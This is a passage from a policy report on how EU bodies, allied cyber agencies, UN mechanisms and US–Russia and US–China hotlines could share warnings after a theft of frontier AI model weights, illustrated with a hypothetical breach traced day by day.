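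An incident is large-scale if it causes more disruption than one state has the capacity to respond to, or if it has a significant impact on at least two member states. It becomes a cyber crisis if it escalates until it stops the EU's internal market from functioning properly or poses serious risks to public safety in several states. A stolen model that could help someone make a pathogen might well pose such a risk. But the theft would first have to qualify as a large-scale incident, and a theft that disrupts nothing qualifies only if officials count possible future harm as an impact.

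The Council also asked EU-CyCLONe to agree on a common scale for incident severity by June 2027. Its factors include lost services, the number and importance of the organisations affected, and financial, reputational and political damage. None of them directly measures what a thief could do with stolen data. Unless EU-CyCLONe adds such a factor, a theft of model weights is likely to rank below an ordinary ransomware attack on a regional hospital.

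Two parts of the blueprint would suit a weight breach better. The presidency's monitoring page can be used for a "possibly developing crisis", so a government could warn others there about a dangerous model before anyone misused it. When an incident calls for action in several sectors, the Commission is supposed to connect EU-CyCLONe with the EU's other crisis arrangements. This could get a warning about a model that can help people make pathogens to health officials, whom the CSIRTs network would not normally reach.

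### What states have shared in practice

The auditors' report suggests that governments often don't use these arrangements. In September 2025, for example, a ransomware attack on an aviation technology supplier disrupted airports in London, Brussels, Berlin, Dublin and elsewhere. None of the affected states notified ENISA or other member states, according to CNA's *Poor data sharing undermining EU cyber defences, auditors say*.

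A formal notice may have seemed pointless because the attack was in the news almost immediately. That excuse would not apply to a breach of model weights, which other governments can't learn about from the news. But the victim and its government would also have more to gain from keeping such a breach secret.

No member state has reported a large-scale incident since 2016, according to CNA, even though WannaCry, a self-spreading ransomware program, hit organisations across Europe in May 2017. Alliancy's *La Cour des comptes européenne épingle le silence des États membres* reports that ENISA had itself noticed cross-border incidents that nobody had reported. The lead auditor, Frédéric Soblet, acknowledged that specific failures are hard to identify because there is no record of information that states never shared. Missing notices also don't prove that nobody talked, since technicians may have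 telephoned each other about the airport attack without sending anything to ENISA.

The auditors covered the years 2022 to 2025 and visited Ireland, Greece and Italy. They also found practical problems:

- The two EU networks had still not formally defined how they work together, according to Eunews. NIS2 has required them to agree on this since 2022, and the blueprint repeated in June 2025 that they should do so without delay.
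- Two cross-border hubs, ATHENA and ENSOC, had not started work because of procurement delays. Such hubs pool monitoring data from at least three states and are supposed to alert both networks to a possible large-scale incident.
- Four member states had not yet turned NIS2 into national law, Alliancy reports.

The auditors recommended a single reporting platform that processes reports in real time, which would require new legislation. The Commission and ENISA accepted the recommendation. Member states may be less willing, since a month later their governments agreed on national entry points for company reports instead of a single European one. EuRepoC's *Cyber Activity Balance 2025* (2026) explains that the Commission had already proposed in January 2026 to strengthen ENISA's operational role, including its participation in both networks. More staff in Brussels or Athens might analyse reports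 faster, but they would still depend on governments to send them.

A more encouraging case followed the audit. On 5 November 2026, ENISA, the Commission, Europol's cybercrime centre and both networks issued a joint warning about attacks on refrigeration systems, three days after the latest incidents. National teams and crisis authorities were still exchanging information about the incidents, according to WAM's *EU urges action to counter cyberattacks targeting refrigeration systems* (2026). The case suggests that the networks can act together quickly, at least when attacks hit several member states and the organisations at risk can act on the advice.

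The EU also tested the blueprint in Cyber Europe 2026, an exercise in which simulated attacks stopped cargo at ports, froze cross-border trains and exposed sensitive passenger information, according to Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises*. Participants had to share information at all three levels and practised calling on the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a pool of incident responders with a budget of €36 million for 2025 to 2027. The blueprint calls for the Reserve's services to be available within 24 hours of a request. The Commission said that lessons from the exercise would help to consolidate the blueprint, as Digital Watch's *EU tests cyber crisis response for rail and maritime networks* reports. Because the disruption was obvious, participants hardly needed to debate whether there was a crisis. An exercise about a theft that caused no visible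 disruption would test the harder decision of whether to raise the alarm.

### How countries outside the EU can take part

Most frontier developers are in the United States or China. If someone stole weights from a data centre in Texas, NIS2 would not require the US government to tell anyone in Europe, and an EU state with a large AI industry might hear about it only from the press. NIS2 does allow EU states to exchange such information with other countries.

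Article 10 lets each national CSIRT exchange relevant information with national teams outside the EU and help them with incidents. When they share information, the CSIRT's government must make the exchange effective and secure, using tools such as the Traffic Light Protocol. The information can include personal data if EU data-protection law allows it. An Irish team, for example, may contact its US counterpart but doesn't have to. Whether it gets anything in return depends on trust, and often on exchanges among allies outside EU law.

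Article 17 lets the EU conclude agreements that allow other countries or international organisations to take part in particular activities of the CSIRTs network and EU-CyCLONe. A country with such an agreement could hear about an incident at the same time as the member states, instead of relying on one team to share the information voluntarily. But the EU has to negotiate these agreements like its other treaties, and that process is far too slow to start after a theft. Governments that hesitate to share incidents with each other might also share less if a US official took part.

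Some neighbouring countries have joined related arrangements. *EU Security Experts to Support Ukrainian Orgs in Case of Cyber-Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the EU has added Ukraine to its Cybersecurity Reserve. This gives Ukraine access to incident responders, but no right to be told about incidents elsewhere. *Cyber resilience before accession* (EUISS, 2026) still lists poor information-sharing between the EU and countries hoping to join it as an obstacle to regional cooperation.

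In a serious case, the EU's foreign-policy chief could also contact other governments. The Council of the European Union asks the chief to help get necessary information to strategic partners, including NATO when relevant. This channel is too slow for sharing server addresses, but it is probably the better one for describing what a stolen model can do, because a foreign minister can act on that description more easily than a technician can.

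### The example breach from Dublin to the other capitals

If the developer in the example breach counts as a cloud provider and takes its European security decisions in Dublin, it would report to the Irish authorities. CNA reports that the Commission took Ireland, France, the Netherlands and Spain to the EU's Court of Justice in July 2026 over late cybersecurity legislation. If Ireland still lacks the necessary law when the theft happens, its authorities can't enforce the NIS2 deadlines, and the process depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate.

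On day 11 the Irish CSIRT receives the early warning and learns that the developer suspects a malicious act with a possible cross-border impact. It has no indicators of compromise yet, and no other member state has an obvious victim. The team could alert its counterparts immediately, but it could tell them little except that something had happened.

When the indicators arrive on day 13, the Irish team can send them, including the receiving server's address, to the other national teams, perhaps with an AMBER label and without the developer's name. Those teams can search their own records and pass the indicators to companies in their countries. The Irish team can also call the national CSIRT of the third country where the server is located. This may be the most urgent call, because perhaps only the authorities there could seize the server. NIS2 does not require the Irish team to make the call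 or the other team to help.

Suppose that on day 15 the French CSIRT, by luck, finds the same intruder in the systems of a French AI company. Two member states are now clearly involved, so it is hard to dispute that the duty to inform affected states applies. The teams can organise a joint response, and if the impact in both countries is significant, EU-CyCLONe has grounds to treat the theft as a large-scale incident. None of this would have happened if the Irish team had not voluntarily shared the traces on day 13.

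If no other team finds a match, the theft remains an Irish incident. The Polish and Portuguese governments may have received a server address without learning that it was connected to a frontier model. To prepare for misuse, they would need a description of the model's abilities, which the developer doesn't have to include in its report. Even if the developer included one, the Irish government would still have to decide whether it could share the description.

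The report takes a different route if only the data centre's operator comes under NIS2 and it reports to the Dutch authorities. They should inform the Irish authorities, since the intruder entered machines in Ireland, and can ask them to use their own supervisory powers over the operator. At least two governments would then know about the theft, but the report would have taken longer to reach Ireland, where investigators could examine the servers.

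### Whether a theft without a patch belongs in the network

One possible objection to reporting a weight breach through the CSIRTs network is that its members share information mainly so that others can fix a vulnerability before attackers exploit it. Log4Shell was well suited to this because affected systems shared the same flaw and a fix existed. After a theft of weights, the other states have nothing to repair. Telling them would not recover the weights, and it would increase the risk that information about the incident leaks.

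NIS2 encourages organisations to exchange information about vulnerabilities, indicators of compromise and attackers' tactics. A national incident response team can use the indicators and tactics to look for an intruder who is already inside a network. If an AI company in Paris finds the intruder before its weights are copied, it benefits as much as it would from a patch. The intruder may also have used a flaw that other organisations can close. If no fix exists yet, users of the affected product can still find ways to reduce the risk in the EU's vulnerability database once the flaw is public.

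But a successful hunt protects the thief's next target without helping the people whom the already stolen copy might endanger. The officials who could help them, such as those who plan for epidemics or attacks on power grids, mostly work in other parts of government.

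## Information sharing among allied cyber agencies

If someone stole model weights from a US developer, the US government would probably learn of it before any other government, and no treaty would oblige it to tell the others. It could still warn them through several existing channels. National incident response teams exchange warnings through membership associations and bilateral agreements, and a small group of intelligence allies shares considerably more. Officials can use these channels without first determining whether an incident meets a legal threshold, but no rule requires them to share what they know.

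### How teams decide whom to trust

FIRST, the association that maintains the Traffic Light Protocol, is the broadest of these groups. At the start of 2026 it had more than 820 member teams in over 110 countries, according to SecurityBrief's *FIRST marks record growth in global cyber defence* (2026). Its members include teams from Google, Airbus and Samsung as well as the national agencies. In an emergency, membership mainly helps a technician in Nairobi, for example, find the right person in Seoul and know that other members have vetted that person's team.

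FIRST relies on personal recommendation to vet applicants. An applicant needs two full members as sponsors, and FIRST's *Guidelines for the Membership Application Process* suggest looking for them at the annual conference. A sponsor then visits the applicant to check that the team meets the requirements and will protect what other members send it (FIRST, 2020). European teams have a similar group, TF-CSIRT, which is separate from the EU's CSIRTs network. Accredited TF-CSIRT members can read restricted information and vote on newcomers, according to the group's *Membership Opportunities*. APCERT, the Asia-Pacific association, dates from 2003 and runs a yearly drill. Its members include the national teams of China, Japan and South Korea, so a message to all members about a stolen American model would also reach Beijing.

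Vetting makes the Traffic Light labels more credible. Under FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, a recipient must ask the source before sharing information more widely than its label allows. A careful sender could therefore report a weight breach in two messages, one labeled GREEN with the server addresses, so that every AI company can search for them, and one labeled RED with the description of the model.

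Perhaps eighty states have no team in FIRST. Fees are a small part of the reason. An undated FIRST flyer lists fees of $2,000 a year plus $800 to apply, with help for teams that can't afford them. The harder requirements are a working team and two sponsors who know it. Politics can also exclude a team. FIRST suspended its Russian and Belarusian members in March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

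Some governments sign bilateral agreements. In July 2022, for example, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) signed a memorandum with its Ukrainian counterpart that covers exchanging information about incidents. Such a memorandum gives officials a contact and permission to talk, but it usually doesn't entitle either side to be told about a particular incident.

### The Five Eyes

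The closest group is the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It grew out of a 1946 agreement between American and British codebreakers to share intercepted signals. In four of the five countries, the national cyber agency is part of the signals-intelligence service. The American agency, CISA, is the exception, but it often works with the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service. So an NSA analyst who spots an intruder's server in intercepted traffic can tell a British colleague over secure lines that both already use, even if no victim has reported anything.

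This background also limits what the partners can pass on, because intelligence agencies generally don't share another agency's material without its consent. If the NSA told the British about stolen weights, the British would need the NSA's consent to tell Ireland.

The five agencies publish some of their AI work together. In April 2024 they issued advice on running AI systems developed by others, announced in CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024). The advice recommends isolating the storage that holds model weights and hardening the interfaces that give access to them. A few months earlier, Germany, Israel and Japan had joined in issuing Australian-led advice on using AI, according to CISA (2024). In June 2026 the heads of the five agencies warned in a statement on NSA's website that AI was rapidly changing cyber risk. The April 2024 advice helps organisations prevent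 the theft of model weights but sets up no procedure for telling another government about a theft.

Even the Five Eyes governments choose case by case what to sign. The agencies that NSA lists for a paper on AI data security come from four of the five countries, with none from Canada.

### Salt Typhoon, from private notice to public advisory

Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group, broke into telephone companies and copied call records and some private communications. The response gives some idea of how fast allied cyber agencies share information.

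| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2021 | Earliest sighting of the server addresses that the allies later published |
| 25 October 2024 | The FBI and CISA announce that they have notified affected companies and shared information with other possible victims |
| 3 December 2024 | The US, Australia, Canada and New Zealand publish advice for telephone companies |
| Mid-February 2025 | Intruders, probably the same group, compromise three devices at a Canadian telecommunications company |
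| 19 June 2025 | Canada's cyber agency and the FBI publish a bulletin about the Canadian case |
| 27 August 2025 | Agencies from 13 countries publish a detailed advisory with technical traces |

The first private notices to companies went out before 25 October 2024, at least ten months before the full public advisory. The first notice between governments is harder to date because agencies rarely publish such notices. Allies were clearly exchanging findings well before August 2025, since the advisory is based on investigations in several countries through July (CISA, 2025). By then the group had grown well beyond the Five Eyes. GovConExec's *NSA, Allied Partners Detail China-Backed Cyberattacks on Critical Networks* lists Japan's National Cyber Office among the authors.

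Because of the delay, some of the published addresses were four years old, and the agencies cautioned that the intruders might no longer use them. Organisations outside the circle of governments that had been sharing information privately got mostly stale indicators, though the description of the intruders' methods was still useful.

The Canadian case is also a reason not to expect too much from early notice. Canada's cyber agency co-signed the December advice about ten weeks before the break-in. The intruders exploited a flaw in Cisco equipment. A fix had been available since October 2023, but the company had apparently not installed it.

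A victim that wants to publish can move much faster. On 8 December 2020 FireEye, a US security company, announced that intruders had stolen the tools it used to test its customers' defences, and released more than 300 countermeasures for detecting or blocking those tools. Five days later it reported that the intruders had been getting into organisations through a tampered update to network software made by SolarWinds. That same day, CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to disconnect the software.

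The theft of FireEye's hacking tools is a closer precedent for a weight breach than most espionage, because the thieves could use what they took to attack others. But each stolen tool had recognisable features that defenders could search for. A stolen model could write new code for each attack, so its developer would have no comparable list of features to publish.

### The distillation warning of September 2026

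On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA published a joint advisory on the distillation of US models by six Chinese firms: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The advisory suggests how the US government might warn others about stolen models, although distillation does not involve stealing weights.

The agencies alleged that the firms had extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. Moonshot AI allegedly distilled 18 US models, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. The firms spread their requests across pools of paid accounts and used grey-market resellers to hide where the requests came from.

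The advisory describes behaviour that AI companies can look for. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists accounts that run day and night, new subscriptions that reach their limits almost immediately, and groups of accounts that act in coordination. These patterns should stay useful longer than server addresses, because changing them makes copying slower or more expensive. The agencies also suggest giving suspected copiers subtly altered answers without telling them. WaterISAC's *Joint Advisory* (2026) shows that the advisory is labelled TLP:CLEAR, so the six firms can read this advice too.

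No allied agency signed the US warning about Chinese AI firms, but the three US agencies that issued it called for information-sharing with "allied nations", according to MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*. Asianet Newsable's *US agencies warn of China's 'industrial-scale' AI data extraction* adds that they listed foreign partners' systems among those affected. The missing signatures are weak evidence of disagreement, because US agencies often publish alone. Less than two weeks earlier, the FBI, NSA and CNMF had issued the 36-page advisory *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026) without allies. In July, by contrast, the NSA and partners had jointly warned about a Russian phishing campaign, according to the NSA's *Press Releases & Statements*.

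A more likely explanation is that the US government saw distillation mainly as an American commercial problem. The agencies addressed their immediate recommendations to US frontier developers, and CISA's acting director spoke of protecting American companies' lead. Canada or Japan would have little reason to sign a document with that aim. A warning about stolen weights could attract more signatures if it explained how the model might harm people in those countries.

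The timing is less encouraging, because the technical advisory came about seven months after Anthropic's disclosure. In February, Anthropic disclosed that three of the firms had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security. On 23 April the White House accused China of distillation on an industrial scale, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In the same memo, it promised to share information with US AI companies, ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’ to Distill AI* reports. The State Department then sent a cable with a global warning that named three of the firms, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation US State Department upgrades AI theft accusations*.

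Such a delay does less damage with distillation than it would after a theft of weights, because AI companies can still interrupt distillation. The US government also had firms to accuse in this case. If it didn't know who had stolen a model, a public warning would embarrass the American victim without putting pressure on anyone else.

Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that measures against distillation, such as sharing threat intelligence, should also help against other threats, including hacking and disloyal employees. This seems sensible, because companies and officials who already exchange signs of distillation would know whom to call if weights were stolen.

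### What US law protects

Agencies' ability to share information about a theft depends on the developer telling somebody. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is the main US law that encourages companies to share such information. Sharing under the act is voluntary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). In return, companies get some protection from lawsuits, from public disclosure and from regulators' use of what they share, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026*.

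Despite its age, the Act suits a weight breach fairly well. Its definition of a cyber threat indicator includes the potential harm from an incident and a description of the information the intruder took. A developer could therefore give CISA the address of the receiving server and at least a basic account of what the stolen model can do, under the Act's protection. But the Act does not cover sharing with foreign governments, so the developer would lack this protection if it called the Irish CSIRT directly.

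The Act has also lapsed, first on 30 September 2025. Companies could still share information after that, but the Act no longer protected new sharing, as Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Allowed to Sunset* explains. Congress has since revived and extended it several times, most recently through 11 December 2026. The House's defence bill would extend it through 2035, and 35 business associations want the final version to keep that provision, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the homeland security committee, insists on adding a provision about speech to any long-term renewal.

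The current extension is part of a stopgap measure (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). In late November, Congress was considering another short-term funding bill, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). That bill could extend the Act again. If the Act lapsed, information that companies had already shared would stay protected, but a developer that discovered a theft the next day would have to decide whether to tell the government without that protection.

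CISA has fewer people to take such a call after losing roughly a third of its staff in 2025, and an acting director still led it in September 2026. The FBI and the NSA could probably investigate one major theft without much help from CISA. But warning hundreds of companies and dozens of foreign teams takes more staff, and much of that work would fall to CISA.

### Where knowledge of the model could come from

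Cyber agencies know far more about intrusions than about what a particular model can do. CISA's playbook, written with industry and international partners, explains how AI companies can voluntarily share information about incidents. Sharing helps if the developer knows what its model can do and is willing to say so. Government AI institutes are a second source of information about capabilities, because several test frontier models, sometimes before release.

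In November 2024, the AI safety institutes of the EU and nine countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, formed an international network. Its mission statement prioritised research, testing, common guidance and wider participation, but included no procedure for members to report incidents to one another. The network has since organised joint tests of models, and its new name, adopted in December 2025, refers to measurement, evaluation and science. It therefore seems to be a scientific collaboration and not yet a channel for reporting incidents.

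If the US AI institute had tested a model that was later stolen, its staff could explain the results to British or Japanese colleagues who know how to read them. They would first need permission, because developers usually require confidentiality when they let an institute test an unreleased model. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association, has argued in *The AI Security Landscape* for building on existing information-sharing mechanisms. A modest way to do that for weight breaches would be to give each national CSIRT a contact at its country's AI institute, if the country has one.

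### The example breach among allies

On day 10 the developer finds the transfer and, on its lawyers' advice, calls the FBI that afternoon. By day 11 the NSA could have compared the receiving server's address with its own records and asked its four partners to do the same. If one of them recognises the server, the allies may identify the intruder before the Irish authorities receive any indicators under NIS2.

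This speed is most valuable if the server is in an allied country, whose police might seize it within a day or two. Even then, the thief would have had ten days to make other copies. If the server is in a country outside the alliance, that country's national team may still belong to FIRST. US officials would then have a contact there, but they couldn't be sure whom that contact would tell.

The theft happened in Ireland, which is not one of the Five Eyes. The developer controls the rented machines and can give their logs directly to the FBI. US investigators would need Irish help to search the data centre or question its staff. If they don't ask for it, the Irish government might learn of the theft only from a NIS2 report, which the developer may not have to file.

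Suppose the allies conclude by day 15 that a foreign intelligence service has the weights. The NSA may want to watch the server quietly. It could give the four partners a full account and send other friendly governments only an address to block, without saying what the intruder had taken. Governments with no such relationship would have to wait for a public advisory, which the thief could read on the same day. On the Salt Typhoon timetable, they would wait at least ten months.

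There are reasons to notify close allies first. Only a few countries have frontier developers or the data centres that serve them, so a small group of governments can search most of the likely next targets. These governments have worked together for decades, and a secret shared with five of them is less likely to reach the intruder than one shared with a hundred. The US government might also tell them something that it would tell nobody if it had to notify every state.

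These are good arguments for the first week, while investigators are still looking for the intruder. They are weaker once the task is to prepare for misuse, because the stolen model can harm people in countries that have no frontier developer and are outside the group that shares the information. Fixing any software flaw the intruder used would protect users everywhere, but it would not prepare a health ministry in Lagos or Lima for a model that could help someone make a pathogen. Neither an alliance nor FIRST gives that ministry a right to be notified of the theft.

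## UN norms, the global contact directory and hotlines between rivals

Nigeria and Peru are outside both the EU and the Five Eyes, but they are members of the United Nations, as are the United States, Ireland and China. UN members have endorsed a set of norms for cyberspace and set up a global directory of officials to contact about cyber incidents. The United States has also agreed on direct lines with Russia and China, which American investigators would probably suspect early after a theft of model weights. All these arrangements allow one government to warn another about a theft, but none requires it to do so.

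### Four norms that come close to a duty to warn

In 2015 experts from twenty governments, including the US, Russia and China, agreed on eleven norms of responsible behaviour in cyberspace. The UN General Assembly then called on all states to be guided by them. The experts described the norms as voluntary and non-binding, and a later group explained in 2021 what each of them expects. Four bear on notices between states:

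| Subject | What the 2015 norm asks | What this means for a weight breach |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging information | States "should consider how best to cooperate" in exchanging information and prosecuting terrorists and criminals | A state that considers sharing and decides against it has followed the norm |
| Requests for help | States should respond to appropriate requests from a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack | Nothing happens until a state that knows of the theft asks for help |
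| Software flaws | States should encourage responsible reporting of flaws and share information on remedies | The norm covers the flaw that let the intruder in, but not the stolen copy |
| Use of territory | States should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts | The norm mainly concerns the country where the receiving server is |

The norm on requests for help could cover the theft of model weights from a data centre, because the 2021 report lets each state decide which infrastructure it considers critical. If Ireland counted large data centres as critical, it could ask for help from the country where the server receiving the weights is located, and that country should offer whatever help it reasonably can.

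The 2021 explanation of the territory norm comes closest to creating a duty to notify. It recommends that an affected state notify the state from which the harmful activity comes, and that the notified state acknowledge the message. It adds that a notice doesn't in itself accuse the recipient, and that acknowledging one doesn't mean agreeing with it. Both points make it easier to write to a government that might be involved. But the recommendation covers only notice to the state where the activity originates, and doesn't mention warning anyone else the stolen model could harm, such as Nigeria or Peru.

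It is also unclear whether a theft of weights would count as an internationally wrongful act. Lawyers normally use the term for a state's breach of its obligations, so a theft by a criminal gang acting alone might not qualify. But the 2021 report also mentions private actors, which suggests the experts wanted the norm to cover them too. A theft by a foreign intelligence service might not qualify either, because there is a long-standing disagreement about whether international law prohibits spying.

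A binding duty to warn might follow from a 1949 ruling by the International Court of Justice. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. The court held that Albania must have known about the minefield and should have warned the ships. By analogy, a government that knows a stolen model is on a server in its territory might have to warn the states in danger. But governments disagree about whether this duty applies online, and the experts avoided the question by making their rule on territory a voluntary norm. Even if the duty does apply, it fits the country with the receiving server better than it fits Ireland, which the stolen copy has already left.

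Another of the eleven norms is that states should seek to prevent the spread of malicious software tools. A model that is very good at hacking might count as one, although most of what it can do is harmless. This norm, too, does not cover notifying anyone after prevention has failed.

### The global contact directory

A government has to know whom to contact before it can send a warning. *Confidence-building measures* (Dominioni, 2026) describes how UN members worked on this problem for more than a decade. Experts first mentioned national contacts for cyber crises in 2013 and proposed a directory of them in 2015. States agreed in 2022 to set one up, and it opened on 9 May 2024 with contacts from 92 states. By October 2025 more than 120 had joined, leaving roughly seventy UN members without an entry.

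States can nominate a diplomatic contact, a technical contact or both. The diplomatic contact typically works in the foreign ministry and the technical contact in the national CSIRT. Having both would help if model weights were stolen, because the technical contact can search for a server address and the diplomatic contact can take a description of the model to the health ministry.

The UN's Office for Disarmament Affairs runs the directory. In June 2024 it ran a first "ping" test, emailing each contact to ask for confirmation of receipt within 24 hours. In March 2025 it held a first simulation exercise, with UNIDIR (the UN's disarmament research institute) and the International Telecommunication Union. States have since agreed that both should happen regularly. A 24-hour reply is fast enough for a diplomatic inquiry but slow for a request to seize a server.

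The office circulated an example template in March 2025, but according to Dominioni states have still not agreed on a standard form for messages, even a voluntary one, so an Irish official would have to decide what to write. A useful message about stolen weights would include the traces the intruder left, a plain explanation of what the model can do, a specific request and the limits on sharing the message. Most contacts have probably never received a message about a frontier model, so the plain explanation may matter more than the format.

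During the negotiations, some states objected to using the directory to pass political judgement on other states' conduct, and others worried about adding a platform for real-time information-sharing. China and the US were among the governments that reacted cautiously to ideas such as a separate list of company contacts. An AI developer therefore can't use the directory to contact foreign governments itself and has to persuade its own government to do so.

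It is hard to find out whether any government has used the directory in a real incident. Dominioni records only meetings, tests and an exercise. The earlier *Operationalizing a Directory of Points of Contact for Cyber Confidence-Building Measures* (Dominioni, 2023) examined ten older directories in disarmament and cyber security, and found that the offices in charge often had no data on whether members used them. Such use is easy to miss because two officials who find each other in a directory can then write or telephone directly. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that governments have not used the directory.

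One of those ten directories belongs to the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime whose members must keep a contact available around the clock. Police can use this network to ask another member to preserve computer data before someone deletes it. The convention also lets members send each other useful information without a request. If the country with the receiving server is a member, the FBI would probably do better to start with this network than with the UN directory, since a police contact is closer to the people who can secure the server. But the network exists to support criminal investigations and has no procedure for warning countries that might be harmed later.

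### What the Global Mechanism could add

The working group that built the directory finished in July 2025. Its successor, the Global Mechanism, is the UN's first permanent forum on cyber security between states and is now responsible for the unfinished template. It held a session in March 2026, and its thematic groups planned to meet from 7 to 11 December.

The Mechanism decides by consensus, so a single government can block a new commitment. States have agreed on eight voluntary confidence-building measures, such as using the directory and exchanging good practice on protecting critical infrastructure. None of them involves announcing an incident. Some governments wanted further measures on reporting software flaws and on cooperation between CSIRTs, but neither became a measure of its own. In the last year of talks, several delegations argued that states should carry out the existing eight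 before adding more. The same governments seem unlikely to agree soon to notify each other about stolen AI models, a more sensitive subject than software flaws or CSIRT cooperation.

A simulation exercise would be much easier to arrange. Dominioni notes that governments accepted practical ideas more readily as support for the directory than as separate new measures. The next exercise could use a theft of model weights as its scenario without anyone having to agree on a new rule. Contacts would at least learn whom to call in their own government.

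### The US–Russia line of 2013

In June 2013 Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin agreed on three ways for their governments to communicate about cyber incidents. The two national response teams would exchange technical information about malicious activity. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which had handled messages about missiles since the late 1980s, would also pass on questions about cyber incidents. In a crisis, the White House's cybersecurity coordinator and a senior official of Russia's Security Council could speak over a secure telephone line.

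The US used the nuclear centres' link on 31 October 2016, about a week before its presidential election, to warn Russia against interfering, according to American press reports at the time. Three weeks earlier, US intelligence agencies had publicly accused the Russian government of directing the theft of emails from American political organisations. Sergei Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, said in 2019 that the two sides had exchanged messages over a closed channel from October 2016 on, and that the US had refused to publish them. So the link seems to have worked technically, but the US used it to complain to the suspected culprit, not to warn Russia about a danger to Russians.

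A later episode is closer to the cooperation that a theft of model weights might require. After Vladimir Putin and Joe Biden met in June 2021, American and Russian officials discussed ransomware gangs operating from Russia. On 14 January 2022, Russia's security service said it had arrested members of one gang, REvil, at the US's request. Rivals can evidently cooperate against criminals, but the arrests came seven months after the summit. Russia invaded Ukraine six weeks after the arrests, and in April a Russian official said that the US had closed the channel.

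### What China promised in 2015

In September 2015 Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that each government would give timely responses when the other asked for information or help with malicious cyber activity. They also agreed to investigate such activity coming from their own territory, report the results to each other, and set up a hotline for requests that stalled. If the thief's server had been in China, the FBI could have invoked this promise. But like the UN norm on requests for help, it applies only after one side makes a request, and it does not oblige either side to volunteer news of a theft.

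The two presidents also promised that their governments would not steal trade secrets to give companies a commercial advantage. A Chinese agency would break this promise if it stole an American model and passed it to a Chinese AI company, but arguably not if it stole the model for the Chinese army. The distinction would matter little to the developer or to the people the model might endanger.

Security companies noticed a drop in Chinese commercial hacking around the time of the agreement, although some dated its start to before the summit. By November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, was saying publicly that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. The written commitments are still a good description of what investigators would want from Beijing after a theft, but nobody should count on China to keep them.

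### The AI incident channel of 2026

The latest hotline is the only one designed for AI. The first American attempt to create it went badly. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes talks in Switzerland in 2024 where the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and changed the subject to US export controls. The two countries did agree in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration then showed little interest in continuing the talks until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both capitals.

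The two governments held their first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, they agreed to set up a channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House wrote of "SI incidents", short for super intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese government wrote of "AI incidents". The two sentences on the channel are otherwise nearly identical, and neither defines "incident".

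On 10 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a direct channel for the US and China to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that he said each side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. The theft of an unreleased American model would fit that description. As of 17 November, there was still no public statement on who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

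Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more communication on AI safety risks, but it doesn't mention the channel. The omission is only weak evidence of a lack of progress, since summit statements can leave things out. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but no written statement included that either, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

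Another round of the dialogue was due by November, according to the September announcements. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November. It is unclear from public reports whether the meeting took place.

The specialists interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the channel to deal with incidents other than weight theft. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent that breaks into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. A theft of weights that has not yet harmed anyone would fit neither description. Triolo adds that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents,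 and then agree on a threshold for telling each other.

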